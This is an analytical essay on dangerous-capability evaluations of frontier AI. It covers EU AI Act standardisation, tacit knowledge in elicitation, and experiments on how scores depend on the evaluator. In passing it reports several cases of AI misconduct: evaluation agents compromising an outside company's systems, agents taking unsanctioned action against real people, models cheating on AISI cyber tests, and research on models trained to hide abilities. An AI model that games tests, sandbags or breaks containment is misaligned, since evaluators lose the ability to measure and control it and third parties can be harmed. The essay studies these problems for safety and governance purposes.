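# Expertise in evaluating frontier AI: where it sits and whether standards bodies can write it down

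## Dangerous capability tests and the standards expected to govern them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The companies that train the most capable models run these tests, usually before release, and so do a few government institutes and independent organisations. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also legally required the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The Act leaves the details of method to technical standards, which committees of experts write by consensus, but no European standard for these models exists yet. Whether a committee could write a good one depends on who knows how to run the tests, how much of their knowledge is public, and how much of their skill can be written down.

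### One cyber evaluation, step by step

An evaluation has roughly seven steps: choose a threat, build tasks, build the software that lets the model act, get the model's best performance, score it, compare the result with a threshold, and decide what to do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, carried out the first five steps on Anthropic's model in April 2026. The model's developer usually carries out the last two, as OpenAI did with its Astra model in August and September 2026.

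Choosing a threat means deciding who attacks, what they attack and where a model would help them. For its main test, AISI chose an intruder who already has access to a company's network and wants to take over all of it. This was a judgement, and a different attacker or a better-defended victim would have led to a different test. Outsiders can only partly inspect that judgement. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its methods, AISI wrote that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them.

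Evaluators designing the tasks must judge how much realism is worth the expense. AISI uses "capture the flag" problems, in which the model breaks into a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text (the flag). Each problem tests a narrow skill. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Real attacks chain many such skills together, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

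The model then needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Much of this is ordinary engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that AISI researchers built with Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the harness had the model summarise the earlier turns and replaced them with the summary. A harness also has to contain the model, and evaluators have failed at this. In 2026, agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. AISI disclosed on its blog that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Tighter isolation lowers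 that risk, but it can also remove tools that a real attacker would have, such as open internet access.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Judgement probably matters most here, because there is no natural place to stop. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The model was still making progress when the tokens ran out, so the result is a lower bound on what it can do.

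McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, five of them with token budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual, and found that the larger budgets raised scores substantially on several. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate them more with each generation. Making many separate short attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, so an evaluator experienced in one kind of test could easily fail to elicit a model's full ability on another. An evaluator who tunes the prompts and the harness on the same tasks used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, which is why AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

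Scoring looks mechanical by comparison. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But a captured flag does not show how the model got it. When AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, all five models it examined had tried to get round the rules, in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Somebody has to decide what such a run is worth. It breaks the rules of the task, yet a real attacker would not keep to those rules either. Failures need reading as well. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure says little about industrial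 equipment. A few weeks later a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

A test score can inform a release decision only if there is a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The definition contains no numbers, and the people applying it must decide how many systems count as "many" and what counts as "hardened".

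On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was at this level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark, ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data. Its staff therefore built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

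Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also evaluated Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the hardest group. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is in tension with OpenAI's finding but does not necessarily contradict it. The targets may have differed, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter category than "hardened". The threshold's wording does not make clear which targets count.

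After the test, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, delayed the release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's testing. OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards reduced the risk far enough, since the test result did not settle whether to release the model. It relied partly on evidence such as a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks.

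Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run most steps of dangerous capability testing on their own models. Government safety institutes also run tests. Britain has AISI, and the United States has CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Third-party evaluators, including Irregular and the research non-profit METR, run their own tests, and some also review developers' tests. Institutes and third-party evaluators normally need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. For example, Anthropic gave AISI the versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on Astra.

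### From the legal duty to a technical standard

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that define this category once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, test it adversarially and document that testing. It also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, in a clause that *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes in full.

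Article 55 requires the evaluation to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But AISI, OpenAI and Irregular each tested with their own tasks, and no agreed protocol specified how many attempts to allow, how many tokens to use or how to treat a run in which the model cheated.

The EU usually fills such a gap with a harmonised standard, a technical document that the recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following the standard is voluntary, but Article 40 of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, gives companies a reason to do so. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a model that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The Commission explains in its answers to common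 questions that, in practice, this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who would have to show that the company did not comply. Article 40 applies to general-purpose models as well as to high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as safety components in products. It also requires the Commission to issue the necessary requests "without undue delay".

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) divides the process into six stages: the Commission makes a request, experts write a draft, national standards bodies comment on it, those bodies vote, the European bodies publish the standard, and the Commission assesses and cites it. For AI, the drafting belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members come mostly through national delegations. Two features of the drafting are relevant to testing.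 A draft moves forward only by unanimity or, failing that, consensus, and a working group can resolve a dispute by leaving out the disputed material. The experts must also keep working drafts and ongoing discussions confidential, which makes it harder for an outside evaluator to point out that a method will not work.

The Act has two other instruments. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, with the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. As enacted in 2024, the article allows this only if the Commission has first asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office draws up with providers and other experts. The Code of Practice of July 2025 covers evaluation among other duties. Article 55 lets providers rely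 on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but doing so brings no presumption of conformity. *Global AI Governance Overview* faults the code for giving too little operational guidance.

### Where standardisation stands

JTC 21 is working on standards for high-risk AI systems in response to a request from May 2023. The request covers risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a few related subjects, but not testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

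Even that work is late. The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and a second one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. In October 2025 the parent bodies adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

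In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the MLex article *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission would first see how the Code of Practice worked, then base standards for general-purpose models on that experience. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

European Parliament Research found that the Commission had still not issued a request as of October 2026. This also appears to rule out using Article 41 for now, because without a request there is no missed deadline or failed standard for the Commission to step in and replace. The duties have nevertheless applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

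The 2030 date still looks plausible, though perhaps a little early. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. Counting from the request, a standard requested in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2030 at the faster pace. The AI Office is still collecting opinions on basic matters. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, of 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. The open questions include how to qualify such people, what they should see and what they may publish. On the same day, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission over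 how open the standard-writing process is, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Three claims

One argument for doubting that a standard will work is that a few organisations hold the expertise, they have published little of it, and a committee cannot codify know-how (turn it into written instructions that someone else can follow) if it can neither see nor check it. These are three separate claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

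Whether the expertise is concentrated depends partly on how many people have run such tests, where they work, which organisations get access to unreleased models, and who keeps the records of past tests. It can be concentrated on some of these measures and not others. Irregular's work on Astra is evidence that people outside the developers and governments have the skill, but also that they needed OpenAI's cooperation to use it. The claim that skill is concentrated would gain support if capable outsiders with the same model and budget still got much less out of the model than the developers do. If outsiders regularly matched the developers' results or found errors in them, the claim would be weaker, because the shortage would then be one of access, which a regulator can change more easily than a shortage of skill.

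A lot of the expertise is public, despite the claim that much of it is unpublished. AISI released Inspect in 2024, a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025 and parts of its internal research software in June 2026. The claim would still hold if a competent stranger, working only from the published record, could not run the same evaluation and get about the same answer because prompts, token budgets or failed runs were missing. Such details may be missing for different reasons. Irregular withheld technical details of flaws that might still be present in working systems, and a developer may have commercial reasons for silence. In both cases someone could write the material down and show it to a committee in confidence. Tacit knowledge is different because it is skill that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

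The last claim, about what a committee can codify, is the hardest to test because no committee has yet tried to write this standard, so the evidence has to be indirect. Different results from separate teams following the same written instructions would support the claim. The speed of change also supports it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI does not offer this as a forecast, but four years at that rate would mean ten doublings, or tasks about a thousand times longer, and any fixed set of test problems would be useless well before then.

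Some know-how, however, can be written down. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's capability across a range of token budgets, stating the protocol, and comparing models at matched budgets. A committee could adopt these recommendations almost unchanged. A standard also may not need to set out a step-by-step method. Pouget and colleagues contrast food safety, where experts can set a numerical limit for lead that a non-expert can apply, with AI, where they expect standards to call for expert judgement whenever they are applied. Such a standard could work if there were a way to check the experts. One candidate is a proficiency test, in which several evaluators measure the same item and compare their results with a known answer or with each other. If such checks work for dangerous capability tests, a committee could set requirements for evaluators without first learning everything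 they know.

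## Theory: four reasons why know-how stays out of documents

An evaluator may be able to get much more out of a model than other people can, yet the method is not in print. There are four possible reasons. The skill may be tacit, so that the evaluator could not write it down even if asked. The method may be a trade secret. Publishing it may do harm, because it would help attackers or let developers train their models to pass the test. Or evaluators may keep changing the method and disagree about what works, so they have nothing stable to write down.

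All four reasons leave a standards committee with a missing document, but the remedies differ. For example, having experienced evaluators draft the document helps when the skill is tacit, but not when the evaluators disagree about the method. Several reasons can apply at once, as they did in the best-known study of tacit skill in science.

### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged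 staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

One British laboratory building a laser had a typical problem with its electrodes. Its source of know-how had sent equations for their shape and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

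A laboratory that succeeds after a visit may have learned things its hosts chose not to publish, so its success does not prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The method was also unsettled; one developer had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Better evidence for tacit skill is that people twice failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. A committee whose members have never run an evaluation would be in the same position as that go-between.

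Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), is about a measurement that others could not reproduce. Q, the quality factor, describes how slowly vibrations in a material die away. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup>, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

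Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian experimenter then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow team became convinced that the Russians were right because they had seen how carefully they worked. The team then tried for three weeks to get a high reading from a crystal the Russian experimenter had left them, and failed. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said, but they still trusted him. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q of over 10<sup>8</sup>.

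Part of what they learned was technique, such as hanging the crystal on a very short thread and greasing the thread with lard, or with skin grease from behind an experimenter's ear. A lot of it was patience. They had been inclined to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas the Russian would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. (Contact was not strictly necessary. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently.)

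This is quite close to the problem of elicitation. Most mistakes in the sapphire experiment lose energy and lower the reading, so a low reading can come from a poor crystal or from poor technique. Similarly, a low score on a dangerous capability test can come from the model's limits or from the evaluator's poor technique. Some errors, such as leaked test material, raise the score, but an evaluator who gives up early will report that a model cannot do something it can.

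The Glasgow team stayed confident through several weeks of contrary evidence, and its confidence turned out to be justified. But a regulator who came to trust a developer's evaluators in the same way would have little protection if those evaluators were wrong, however careful and likeable they were.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue from the historical record and designers' recollections that people can lose such skill. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and making them again would partly mean reinventing them. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller to stay away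 from Los Alamos because he thought bomb design would be too easy to be worth Teller's time. The laboratory ended up employing thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering. The physicists badly underestimated the work, but its size doesn't show that it couldn't be written down.

If tacit skill were the main reason evaluation methods are not written down, experts would sometimes try in good faith to write complete instructions. Capable newcomers still could not carry out the evaluations from them until they had worked alongside the experts. An organisation that lost its evaluators would also lose the ability to evaluate, however good its files were. The remedy would be some form of apprenticeship, such as secondments or joint testing.

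### The economists' reply

Spinardi and MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If knowledge cannot be formulated, nobody can put it into a standard, but whether people write down the rest depends on effort and incentives.

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, set aside knowledge that nobody could ever articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrate on knowledge that people could articulate but have not. They argue that whether people write it down depends on the costs and benefits they expect. Kimble explains this scheme in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*.

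They also think that observers often mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. The members of a research group may know their manual so well that nobody opens it, and a visitor concludes they have none. This does not fit the TEA laser very well, since its builders held contradictory theories and had no manual. The argument about costs fits better. Collins estimated that one sentence saying the electrodes did not need precise machining could have saved a laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. The people who could have written it were competitors and had no reason to. Even in the sapphire case, the Russians could have put the length of the thread and the degree of vacuum in a paper. The right amount of grease was harder to describe, because the experimenters judged it by eye and had no words for it.

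Writing down know-how has drawbacks beyond the time it takes. Kimble notes that people in a new field must first agree on a vocabulary and then keep the document up to date, which is expensive while the activity is still changing. A company that writes down its know-how also makes it easier to copy. On this view, trade secrecy and unsettled methods are two of the drawbacks that discourage writing. They should still be considered separately from the labour of writing, because paying someone to write covers the labour but does not stop a method from going out of date.

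If know-how is missing only because nobody gains by writing it down, documents should appear soon after somebody pays for or requires them, and newcomers should be able to follow them. AISI fits the first half of that prediction. A government institute has more to gain than a company does from other people using its methods, and AISI has published several of its own, though this doesn't show whether newcomers can follow them successfully.

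Kimble doubts that what to write down can be cleanly separated from what to leave tacit. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, held that readers need unwritten skill to make sense of written instructions. Trying to write down the part that can be written can also record the wrong thing. When Xerox first tried to capture its employees' knowledge, it recorded how the company thought the work should be done and missed what people had learned from doing it, which later proved vital. A standards committee could easily make the same mistake by describing a tidy version of evaluation that experienced evaluators wouldn't recognise.

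Cowan and colleagues expect a dispute to produce a written rule when some authority can settle it. Without such an authority, people tend to follow personal gurus. A standards committee could be that authority, but JTC 21's working groups may drop disputed material, so the finished standard could lack rules on the points where evaluators most need them.

### Secrets, hazards and unsettled methods

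A trade secret usually is, or could be, written down, and how much its holders reveal depends on who is asking. When Collins studied the laser builders, one laboratory let him see apparatus that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. The most helpful British laboratory was a government defence establishment that was far ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them. If trade secrecy were the main obstacle in AI, developers would explain their elicitation methods more fully to a regulator bound by confidentiality than to each other, and an evaluator who changed employers could reproduce the method at the new one. Developers plausibly have a commercial motive for secrecy, since prompts and harnesses that raise a model's test score may also improve their products. Confidential disclosure, required by law if necessary, would solve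 this problem.

Some know-how may also stay out of documents because sharing it could be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an April 2025 conference of more than 100 AI scientists, company staff and officials, says that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". It also recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers cannot game them. The remark about sharing methods is cautious and gives no example, so it is evidence that experts take the concern seriously, but not that the concern explains most of what is missing.

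If this were the main reason know-how stays out of documents, evaluators would share their methods fully with vetted colleagues, including those at rival organisations. In public they would withhold the hazardous parts, such as working attack prompts, but still publish token budgets and scoring rules. They would also release more once a software flaw was fixed or a test set retired. Vetted access is the obvious way to share material that helps attackers, but a published standard could never contain it. A spoiled test is easier to deal with because evaluators can write new tasks, as OpenAI did for Astra with recently disclosed browser flaws.

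*The Singapore Consensus* also describes "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs. This would protect both sides' secrets during a test, but nobody else would learn from it how to run one.

Know-how may also stay out of documents because nobody has a settled method to write down. *The Singapore Consensus* calls the science of evaluating dangerous capabilities "nascent" and finds that approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Its example is a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. That assessment dates from 2025, but the results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a choice as basic as the token budget was still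 unsettled a year later.

When a method is unsettled, experts who can see each other's work in full still disagree about how to do it, and each group often revises its own protocol. With tacit skill, by contrast, experienced people get consistent results but cannot fully explain how. Settling a method takes research, especially comparisons of methods on the same model. Pressing a committee to write a standard sooner could lock in a method that evaluators were about to abandon.

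### Which parts of elicitation are craft?

Evaluators could hand over a large part of elicitation today. The harness is code, the prompt is text, and the token budget, number of attempts and list of tools are settings that fit on a page. In this respect elicitation is much easier to pass on than laser building. A copied laser could differ from the original in ways nobody had noticed, such as the inductance of a transformer, whereas a copied program is identical. Scores may still vary, because models respond with some randomness and developers change or withdraw model versions.

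Collins lists "turnkey" packaging as one way an experiment can stop depending on tacit skill, and a harness that anyone can download comes close. Steinmueller argues more generally in *Economics of knowledge codification* that the boundary between tacit and codifiable knowledge moves as the technology for codifying improves.

The way evaluators arrive at the settings is harder to hand over, and a package of final settings need not include it. When a model fails a cyber task, someone has to read the record of the run and work out whether the model lacked the skill, misused a tool, refused to go on or ran out of tokens. Each diagnosis suggests a different change to the prompt or the harness. After every change, someone has to decide whether another is worth trying, the same judgement the Glasgow physicists had to learn by watching.

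People can write down some of this judgement as they study it. For example, an experienced evaluator may have had a hunch about which kinds of test reward many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues measured this and published the results.

Evaluators could also adopt a remedy Collins proposed for physics and report how hard a result was to get. His imaginary example is a laboratory that needed 17 months and about 165 runs for its first success and now needs about 7 runs for a new sample. An elicitation report could state how many prompts and harness versions the team tried, how long it spent, and whether the last few changes were still raising the score. Readers would know roughly how long to persist before concluding that a model lacks an ability. The team could publish these figures without revealing any prompts, so trade secrecy and danger would be weak reasons to withhold them.

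A fairly simple experiment could show how much know-how written records leave out. One capable team would receive the complete code, prompts, settings and logs from an evaluation. A second team would receive the same files and also spend a few weeks with the people who made them. Both teams would probably get about the original score on the original model, so they would then evaluate a new model that needed different elicitation. If the team with only the files fell well behind, the important skill would be working out new prompts and settings, which a standard containing the current ones would not teach. If that team kept up, Cowan and colleagues would be largely right about elicitation, and the main obstacle would be a lack of incentive to write the know-how down.

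## Experiments: how far a result depends on the evaluator

If every competent team got about the same result from a model, it would hardly matter that a few organisations hold most of the expertise. Researchers can check this by keeping the model fixed and changing how they test it, and the score often changes a lot. That alone doesn't show that evaluators need rare skill, because a score can rise when the evaluator spends more on tokens or switches on a setting that anyone could have used.

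### How much a finished model can gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of many answers. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper converts the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique as it does with it.

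For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned (trained further on a small amount of data) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

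Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Published techniques are also mostly ones that worked, so the average gain is probably too high. Still, because the gains were this large, they suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. A regulator could use such a buffer to allow for poor elicitation without knowing how to improve the elicitation itself.

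### Three scores on one hacking benchmark

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at about high-school level. Successive teams reported scores of 29%, 72% and 95% on it, the last from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts behind all three scores, which are less directly comparable than they appear.

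Google DeepMind's 29% came from Gemini 1.0, which solved 24 of 81 tasks. The 72% came from EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, which solved 72 of 100. Palisade's agent scored 95% by solving 81 of 85. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose its actions, the stronger o1-preview did the planning, and it had five attempts at each task. Palisade had dropped 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 85% of the rest, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 points to about 11.

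Palisade did not run Gemini 1.0 in its own harness, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between 29% and 95% came from the model. But it did run GPT-4o in both a basic harness and its final one:

| Harness | Model | Attempts per task | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Basic | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Final | GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 |
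| Final | GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | 5 | 81 |

In the same basic harness, o1-preview solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4o, so different models could explain a good part of the gap between DeepMind and Palisade. But GPT-4o alone rose from 30% to 92%, an increase nearly as large as the whole gap between the two teams. Extra attempts account for the smaller share of that increase. Even with ten attempts, the basic harness solved only 43 tasks, so at least 36 of the 53 additional tasks needed the better harness.

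Two things probably inflate the final scores. Palisade developed its agents on the same tasks it scored them on, and the agents sometimes submitted flags from other tasks, which suggests that some answers were in the training data. The second problem affects the GPT-4o comparison less, because the model in the basic harness was trained on the same data.

The improvements were ordinary. Palisade let the model see more of each command's output, gave it more turns, installed tools it had tried to use, and had it reason before each action, a published technique called ReAct. Removing any one feature of the harness reduced the number of tasks solved by at most eight. Palisade later said the work took five weeks. It seems to me more likely that earlier testers stopped too soon than that they lacked a particular skill.

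### Recovering abilities that someone has hidden

Evaluators normally can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a known ability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, on tasks such as writing code and solving mathematics problems.

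When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of its hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of that performance. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

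They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers without showing it any. This often worked but was less reliable. On mathematics, the locked model so rarely gave a correct answer that there was little to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still revealed these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a code-writing task. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

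In these experiments, an ordinary engineer with fine-tuning access and a few good examples would often do better than a good prompt writer without that access. Access can therefore substitute for a lot of skill, but experts are still needed to write the examples. A test of advanced hacking needs examples from someone who can do advanced hacking, and nobody can write them for abilities beyond any human's.

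The main experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues used small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and locked abilities behind a password, which is an unusually neat way to hide them. In a toy test, models that had learned the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards. Fine-tuning of this kind also gives no estimate of what a model could do with better tools.

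### Tokens, attempts and feedback

Spending more money can partly substitute for skill. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness for all the models in their main experiment, so the engineering stayed the same while the token budget changed. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, although they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points.

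Larger budgets barely raised scores on some other tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget about 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, also added 0.3 points, but its usual budget was already large. On AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, however, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores are all lower bounds.

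Scores also depend on whether the harness gives models feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked, so a cyber test can fairly give that feedback. But someone following a model's advice on a biology experiment might wait weeks for an unclear result, so a test that corrected the model instantly would overstate how much the model helps.

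Even in cybersecurity, more tokens don't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that bigger token budgets raised scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, but didn't meaningfully improve them on a test of investigating attacks. In a joint exercise by several countries' institutes, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely raised one model's score on Cybench.

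A larger token budget can't always replace a good harness either. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with a specialised harness for finding and exploiting flaws in the software of AI agents. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks at its default budget and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. When both had the same budget, Codex reached 46.3% and the specialised harness 59.3%. These figures are for whole systems, so any difference between their underlying models would also affect the results.

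A budget can also be so small that the test measures nothing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of multiple-choice security questions that limits each answer to five tokens. The service hosting the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The scoring program then searched the error messages for the letters A to D, counted a few as correct answers, and reported a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%. Reading a few of the raw outputs would have revealed the error.

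### Two competent teams on opposite sides of a threshold

Figures in AISI's *More compute, more capability* show how a reasonable choice of token budget can decide a safety verdict. A model's "80% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with 50 million.

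Suppose a company's policy requires stricter safeguards once a model's horizon reaches two hours. The threshold and the two teams in this example are invented, but the measurements are AISI's. Both teams test the same model with the same tasks and scoring, and neither makes a mistake, but they allow the model different numbers of tokens. Team A allows 2.5 million, the limit AISI used when it estimated how fast cyber abilities were growing. It finds a horizon of 40 minutes and reports that no new safeguards are necessary. Team B allows 50 million, finds a horizon of 4 hours, and reports that stricter safeguards are necessary.

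It's possible to estimate where the verdict changes. Twenty times as many tokens gave a horizon six times as long. If the horizon H grows as a power of the budget B between those two points, the exponent is log 6 / log 20, or about 0.6, so

H ≈ 40 minutes × (B / 2.5 million)<sup>0.6</sup>.

This reaches two hours at about 16 million tokens. A team that stopped at 10 million would agree with Team A, and one that stopped at 20 million would agree with Team B.

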